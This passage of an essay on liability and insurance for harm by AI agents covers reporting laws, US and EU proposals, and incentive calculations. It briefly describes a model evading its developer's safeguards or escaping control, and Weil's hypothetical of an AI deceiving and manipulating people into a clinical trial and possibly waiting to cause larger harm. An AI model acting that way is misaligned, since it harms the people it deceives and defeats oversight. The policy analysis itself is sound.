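Congress has promised to consider compensation beyond that sum. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid the living expenses of families who had evacuated, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault.

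*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Developers would have strict, exclusive but limited liability for catastrophic events, and would have to insure against it. According to the paper, liability would make it harder for new companies to enter the industry, but scholars it cites expect the industry to become a natural monopoly anyway.

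Pooling is the hardest part to copy. Six frontier developers paying $166 million each would raise only about $1 billion, so each would have to pay far more or the government would have to step in much sooner. Channelling also depends on knowing who the operator is. A nuclear plant has one licensed operator, but a harmful agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's instructions. A statute could name the model's developer, but this would relieve a careless deployer of liability. The worker would gain nothing from a scheme limited to catastrophes. If legislators extended it to ordinary injuries, she would have to prove only that the agent caused her injury.

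### Incident reports

Reporting laws don't compensate victims, but they show how legislators can describe harmful AI behaviour without the word "accident". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these include tampering with a model's weights or stealing them, if this leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and "loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

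Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, including conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Another kind is evading "the control of its frontier developer or user" (quoted in Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*). The comparison with human crimes avoids the difficulty that Rhode Island's bill faces, because it decides only whether a company must file a report.

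The categories still leave out a lot. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed some of them to incidents that cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count, if at all, as an evasion of safeguards. The ventilation agent was not a frontier model. Even if it had been, "loss of control" is a better description of an agent that escapes than of one that does its job badly within its permissions.

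New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. This wording comes closer to describing a learned objective than "loss of control" does. The definition of critical harm also included conduct that would amount to any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, whereas California's law lists particular crimes. Later amendments brought the New York law much closer to California's.

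An incident report could become important evidence, because American courts generally allow a claimant to use a company's own statements against it. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, but that does not make them privileged, and a claimant who sues can ask the court to order the developer to hand over the report or the logs behind it. The report would help to prove what happened and when the developer knew, though a report filed within days may turn out to be wrong. It would not prove carelessness, since even a careful company can lose control of a model.

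The first report of an escape may have its main effect on the next case, because it makes a similar escape easier to foresee. In an insurance dispute, the first report supports the developer, because "loss of control" suggests that the developer neither intended nor expected what happened. But if the developer changes nothing and someone is hurt the following year, the insurer can cite the same report against the developer.

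### Brussels and Washington

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) attributes the failure to disagreement among member states. The proposal applied to claims based on fault, although Alexander and colleagues list strict liability among its features. A claimant would still have had to show that a company breached a duty of care. If she did, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The court could also have ordered the company to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The withdrawal has little effect on the worker, since the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers her injury, but it has more effect on a business with purely financial losses.

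In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But legal experts interviewed for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) said there are few precedents on who pays when an agent goes wrong or how careful its developer has to be. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also supported the Rhode Island bill, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something criminal by human standards (Stanciuc, 2026).

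Congress has several proposals, and none appears to have become law by early December 2026. Most would keep some version of the questions about fault, foreseeability or defect:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment when agents hack other systems. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that their bill includes criminal as well as civil liability.
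- The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim, with theories that include defective design, failure to warn and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.
- A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

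Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) goes furthest. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for outsiders to sue, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

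Federal legislation could also take remedies away. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. It might override a law like Rhode Island's, or California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously. The worker would be even worse off if courts read the override to cover ordinary state tort law, because her negligence and product liability claims both depend on that law.

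## How does the classification affect what developers spend on safety?

A rule that makes the developer pay the poisoned worker also affects how much the developer spends on safety beforehand. A company that never pays for injuries has little financial reason to prevent them, apart from its reputation, while one that pays for all of them has as much reason to protect a stranger as to protect its own property. Economists call this internalising the harm, and many regard it as the main purpose of tort law. Whether the harm counts as an accident matters because it helps decide whether the developer, its insurer or the worker bears the loss.

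### Who bears the $4 million?

On the earlier figures, the ventilation agent causes an average of two $2 million injuries a year across its 1,000 buildings, or $4 million of expected harm. A minimum airflow in every building costs $1 million a year and cuts the expected harm to $0.4 million. (Most of that cost is electricity, which the property company pays for, so suppose the developer has to lower its price to match.)

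A developer that pays for every injury will spend $1 million on the safeguard to save $3.6 million in compensation, but one that pays for none will not. Between these extremes, the decision depends on how many victims win. Suppose only one in four can prove her case, perhaps because courts describe the risk so narrowly that it looks unforeseeable. The developer then expects to pay $1 million a year without the safeguard and $0.1 million with it. The $0.9 million saving is slightly less than the cost of the safeguard, so the developer leaves it out.

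Insurance can remove the incentive that liability gives developers to spend on safety. If the premium is a flat $4 million plus expenses, the developer still pays $1 million for the safeguard, but the insurer gets the $3.6 million saving, so the developer leaves the safeguard out. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. If the insurer checks for the safeguard and charges $0.4 million when it is present, the developer gets the saving through a lower premium and installs the safeguard.

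An insurer could get part of this effect in cruder ways. One is a deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. The safeguard prevents 1.8 injuries a year on average, so a deductible above about $556,000 per claim would make it worth buying. The insurer could also raise the premium after claims. That works fairly well for 1,000 separate buildings, because a fall from two injuries a year to one every five years soon shows in the claims record, but it does nothing about a loss that happens once in 500 years.

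None of this works without liability, since a company that wouldn't have to compensate anyone for harm has no reason to buy liability cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, criticises that report for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies take into account the costs they impose on others.

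If a court rules that the harm was not an accident, the developer loses its cover. A developer with plenty of money then has to pay the $4 million itself, which gives it a strong reason to buy the safeguard. If premiums are flat, a narrow reading of "accident" can therefore make a rich developer more careful than a broad reading would. But the developer has to be able to pay and has to know in advance that it has no cover, and after the Meta ruling few companies can be sure how a court will read their policies.

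### When one update hits every building

Suppose instead that the danger is a single faulty update that would stop the fans everywhere at once. The yearly chance is 1 in 500 and the loss is $2 billion, or one $2 million injury per building. The expected harm is still $4 million a year, and the safeguard still removes nine-tenths of it for $1 million. But this developer has assets of $200 million and no insurance, and it can't lose more than it has. The safeguard saves it only

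(1/500 − 1/5,000) × $200 million = $0.36 million

a year, so it doesn't buy it. The developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages it might owe. It would need assets of about $556 million before the safeguard paid for itself.

The developer is unlikely to buy full cover voluntarily. It would cost at least $4 million a year, while going without costs the developer $0.4 million on average, so most of the premium would protect other people. A law requiring $2 billion of cover would restore the incentive to use the safeguard, provided that insurers could supply that much and charged developers less if they had the safeguard.

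There is good evidence that companies respond to whether they will have to pay for the harm they cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites two studies of environmental harm. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that liability for long-term hazards had apparently led large companies to leave dangerous work to small ones with few assets to lose. Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post security for the damage they might leave behind. He found in 2019 that about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and that groundwater contamination fell.

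It is less clear that the leading AI companies are judgment-proof. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed investors to put in more money. Those figures date from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much larger since.

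Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that other distortions matter at least as much. They include the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that costs one company money and helps all its competitors. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a disaster. This is plausible, but it is only an intuition, and we can infer little from it about a ventilation company with $200 million. The arithmetic above probably explains most of that company's spending on safety.

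### The reward for not looking

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer knows the odds of harm. In practice, the developer has to pay to learn them, and a claimant may later use the findings against it.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that training has left the agent with a dangerous habit, which would injure fifty people in a year and cost $100 million. A thorough test costs $0.1 million. If the test finds the habit, retraining the agent and delaying its release cost $25 million. Testing therefore costs

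$0.1 million + (10% × $25 million) = $2.6 million

on average, and prevents $10 million of expected harm. A developer that had no insurance but could pay the damages would run the test.

A developer with $100 million of cover, at a premium that ignores testing, would not look for the habit, because it is $2.6 million better off not knowing. If it doesn't look and the habit exists, the injuries are accidents from its point of view and the insurer pays. If it looks and finds the habit, it has to spend the $25 million or else sell an agent that it knows is dangerous. If it sells the agent, it could lose its cover. It could also face punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. California and several other states do not allow insurers to pay these damages.

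This problem has long existed in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it is worse for frontier AI, for two reasons. First, regulators can require makers of cars and chemicals to test their products or report what they find, but AI developers face little comparable regulation. Second, hardly anyone outside the AI companies has the expertise to find the risks, so society depends on the companies to look for them.

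Failing to run a cheap test is itself careless under the Hand formula, so skipping the test doesn't protect the developer from the worker's claim. Ramakrishnan also points out that when a model misbehaves badly enough, a jury can infer that its developer either failed to test it properly or knew of the risk. He would let a claimant reach the jury by proving only such a malfunction. The fans-off habit would probably qualify, since one version of his proposal covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation.

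Liability insurance can leave a developer better off not testing its AI agent, because these policies cover carelessness. If the developer never tested the agent, it owes damages to a worker the agent harms, but its insurer pays them. If it tested the agent, found the harmful behavior and sold the agent anyway, it may owe more and have to pay without insurance.

Courts could remove the advantage of not looking by asking what the developer *should* have expected, as Virginia does. The developer would then lose its cover whether or not it looked, so it would gain nothing by not looking. But merely careless companies would lose their cover too, and many of their victims would go unpaid. A narrower approach is to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company counts as knowing a fact if it believes the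 fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that puts the probability at 10% falls well short of that standard. The simplest remedy is probably for insurers to make the test a condition of cover and ask for the results.

Ramakrishnan suggests several statutory remedies. For example, a developer that loses a case could owe extra damages if it took no reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or if it had never hired independent evaluators. The developer's directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that any of this would be enough and concludes that government or independent experts need the power to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

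### Weil and the near misses

Gabriel Weil, who has made the best-known case for strict liability, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence courts ask too narrow a question. If a driver runs someone over in an SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a system that nobody understands. He would treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, so that a developer pays for harm even if it followed best practice.

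If that rule applied to the ventilation developer, it would mainly change the incentive to develop safeguards that don't exist yet. Under negligence, a developer that has installed the minimum airflow pays nothing for the remaining $0.4 million of expected harm, so it gains nothing by finding a way to reduce that harm. Under strict liability, it would gain up to $0.4 million a year by finding one. This is an advantage of strict liability in a field where the best known precautions are not very good.

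Strict liability doesn't help with the $2 billion update, because the developer still can't lose more than $200 million. Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses to address this problem. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. This fairly small incident shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal. A more capable system with the same tendency might wait until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the developer pay for the harm to the participants and for the risk of the larger disaster, since nobody could collect the damages for that disaster after it happened.

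Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, he thinks punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

The ventilation developer's numbers are small enough that ten near misses per disaster are sufficient. Suppose that for every update that stops the fans everywhere, ten are caught after injuring one person. The yearly chance of a near miss is then 1 in 50. If each near miss costs the developer $200 million in punitive damages, it expects to pay $4 million a year, which equals the full expected harm of the disaster. A safeguard that prevents nine-tenths of near misses saves the developer $3.6 million a year, so it buys one.

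American law doesn't currently allow this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and $200 million is a hundred times the injured person's $2 million. If a court awarded nine times the compensation, or $18 million, the safeguard would save the developer about $0.7 million a year, including what it saves on the disaster itself. That is again less than the safeguard costs. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but not the constitutional limit.

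The proposal also assumes that whatever prevents near misses prevents disasters. The minimum airflow prevents both. But a developer facing huge penalties for small incidents might look for a cheaper way to prevent only those, such as testing each update in one building for a day. That test would catch an update that fails immediately but miss one that fails in every building a week later. Weil accepts that liability works badly where there are few warnings, and that it won't make companies pay for safety research that mostly benefits their competitors.

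### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. Courts may excuse a driver who takes the scenic route, because social norms allow it, but he sees no similar norm that allows a company to release an AI system it knows might behave dangerously. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can breach its duty of care by marketing a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence he thinks would invite punitive damages. The developers in the cases he found all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

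He also argues that strict liability discourages developers from offering useful capabilities. Suppose a user asks a model for code that a criminal could misuse. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the misuse but collect little of the benefit to honest users and the people they help, so it would make the model refuse too often. Weil proposes subsidising beneficial AI to address this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about this piece of code, and that nobody could administer a separate subsidy for every capability. His argument is good for general-purpose models but weak for the ventilation agent, because the property company gets most of the benefit and pays for it.

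He argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Under strict liability, a developer that would lose everything anyway has no reason to make the disaster smaller. Under negligence, extra precautions might persuade a jury that the developer was careful and therefore not liable. He adds that the company's lawyers can use this prospect to argue for more safety work.

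In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and chooses among three safety programmes. The table adds the developer's average cost under each programme, counting both the spending on the programme and the chance of losing the $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme |
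|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $200m |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme. Under negligence, it picks the advanced programme if it expects courts to require that one, because $50 million then buys complete protection from liability. The comprehensive programme is by far the best for everyone else, since it prevents another $800 million of expected harm for $150 million. But if courts require it, the developer goes back to the basic programme and accepts the risk of liability. Ramakrishnan is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is limited. For the ventilation developer with $200 million, negligence raises the yearly value of the safeguard from $0.36 million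 to $0.4 million, which is still far below the price.

Weil's point about best practice also counts against this defence. Negligence gives a developer a reason to meet whatever standard a jury will accept, and in a young field that standard may be low. Ramakrishnan concedes that tort law fails near bankruptcy under either rule, and that it can make things worse. A developer that has caused a ruinous harm but has not yet lost the lawsuit has little left to lose. It might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, such as racing to build a more powerful system.

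### Paying for the same injury twice

Geistfeld warns that strict liability can raise insurance costs by duplicating coverage. Many people who get hurt already have health insurance or other cover. When a company's liability insurer also pays for their losses, the public has in effect bought two policies for the same injury, the second through higher prices. Making companies liable for many more injuries would greatly increase this duplication, and Geistfeld argues that the extra cost could outweigh any gain in safety.

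Suppose $0.5 million of the worker's $2 million loss is medical bills that her health insurer already pays. If negligence law has already persuaded the developer to install the minimum-airflow safeguard, strict liability adds $0.4 million a year in claims, of which $0.1 million covers bills that health insurance would have paid anyway. It prevents no injuries unless the developer finds a better safeguard, so Geistfeld's argument is persuasive in this case. But if so few victims can prove carelessness that the developer leaves the safeguard out, strict liability would prevent $3.6 million of harm at a cost of $1 million, and the duplicated cover would be trivial by comparison.

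The disagreement between Weil and Geistfeld therefore depends a good deal on whether negligence works in practice, which Weil doubts and Ramakrishnan defends. Geistfeld's objection still partly applies to Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, because the rule would help more claimants win and so duplicate more insurance cover. But it would do so mainly where the developer was probably careless, which is where the gain in safety is likely to be largest.

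Geistfeld's argument is weaker for bystanders than for customers. A customer who pays more for a product with built-in insurance may reasonably object that she was already insured. The office worker doesn't buy the ventilation software, and her share of any price increase is tiny compared with what she could lose if the air is unsafe. The argument also has little bearing on catastrophes, where the main worry is that nobody will have enough insurance.

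Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for physical injuries. He would replace lawsuits over these injuries with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with scheduled benefits. He argues that, under certain conditions, liability without fault deters better than negligence liability and spreads losses more fairly. One condition is that the remaining risk is idiosyncratic and insurable, so that the product's price can reasonably include insurance. The fans-off habit in a single building seems to meet that condition, but an update that stops the fans in 1,000 buildings does not.

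### Do insurers make their customers safer?

If insurers charged careful companies less, most of these problems would shrink. Insurers have a mixed record of reducing harm. Trout cites American car insurers, which paid for a research institute, developed crash ratings before the government did and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. One study found that drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But a 2004 study found that the spread of car insurance had increased traffic deaths through moral hazard. Insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and those that cover employment claims have tended to coach employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating staff better.

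Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI, and its record is discouraging. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a 2012 meeting of experts that the US Department of Homeland Security called to help the market grow. The hope was that insurers would use their claims data to learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but insurers largely did neither. Companies hid incidents that they had no duty to report, so the data were poor. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and many doubled or tripled their premiums.

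Insurers also had trouble judging how secure a customer was. Their long questionnaires might establish that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but not that it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most premiums came to depend on a company's revenue and industry, much like the flat premium that led the ventilation developer to leave out its safeguard. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the same two scholars, adds that the lawyers whom insurers supply after an incident sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case a claimant obtains the record. Insurers thus lose the information they would need to reward good safeguards, for much the same reason that a developer may prefer not to test.

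Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* offers a more favourable reading, crediting nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout points out that cyber insurance claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite two global attacks that year, one of which cost insurers about $3 billion. Trout blames the later surge in claims mostly on the pandemic. But a low ratio of claims to premiums shows only that insurers charged enough, whether or not their customers became more secure. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent.

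Trout replies that even crude premiums do some good, because they rise with the size of a business and so discourage companies from expanding a risky activity too fast. If an insurer charged the ventilation developer $4,000 per building, with or without the safeguard, the developer might install the agent in fewer buildings, but the agent would be just as dangerous in each one.

AI will probably be harder to assess than computer security for most kinds of harm. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and common enough to be counted. For agents in general, there is little agreement on which safeguards work. Even honest answers on an insurer's form would not have revealed what the ventilation agent did between readings.

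Trout would require a few leading developers to carry very large policies that cover only catastrophes, preferably from a single mutual insurer that they own together. With so much at stake and so few customers, the insurer could not safely wait for claims data, but it could draw on the developers' own engineers. The nuclear industry has similar arrangements. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, because the developer would still bear the risk itself. The plan answers the objection that insurers lack expertise better than it answers the worry about independence, because the developers would own the insurer that inspects them. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require audits and incident reports now than wait for insurers to act.

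Insurers mostly do not set safety standards for AI at present. CSIS describes them as "regulating by withdrawal", because they exclude the risk instead of specifying what would make it insurable. An exclusion still affects spending. A ventilation developer with enough money to pay its victims would face the whole $4 million a year and should install the minimum airflow. A developer with little money would face only a small part, and the people in its buildings could end up with neither the safeguard nor the insurance.
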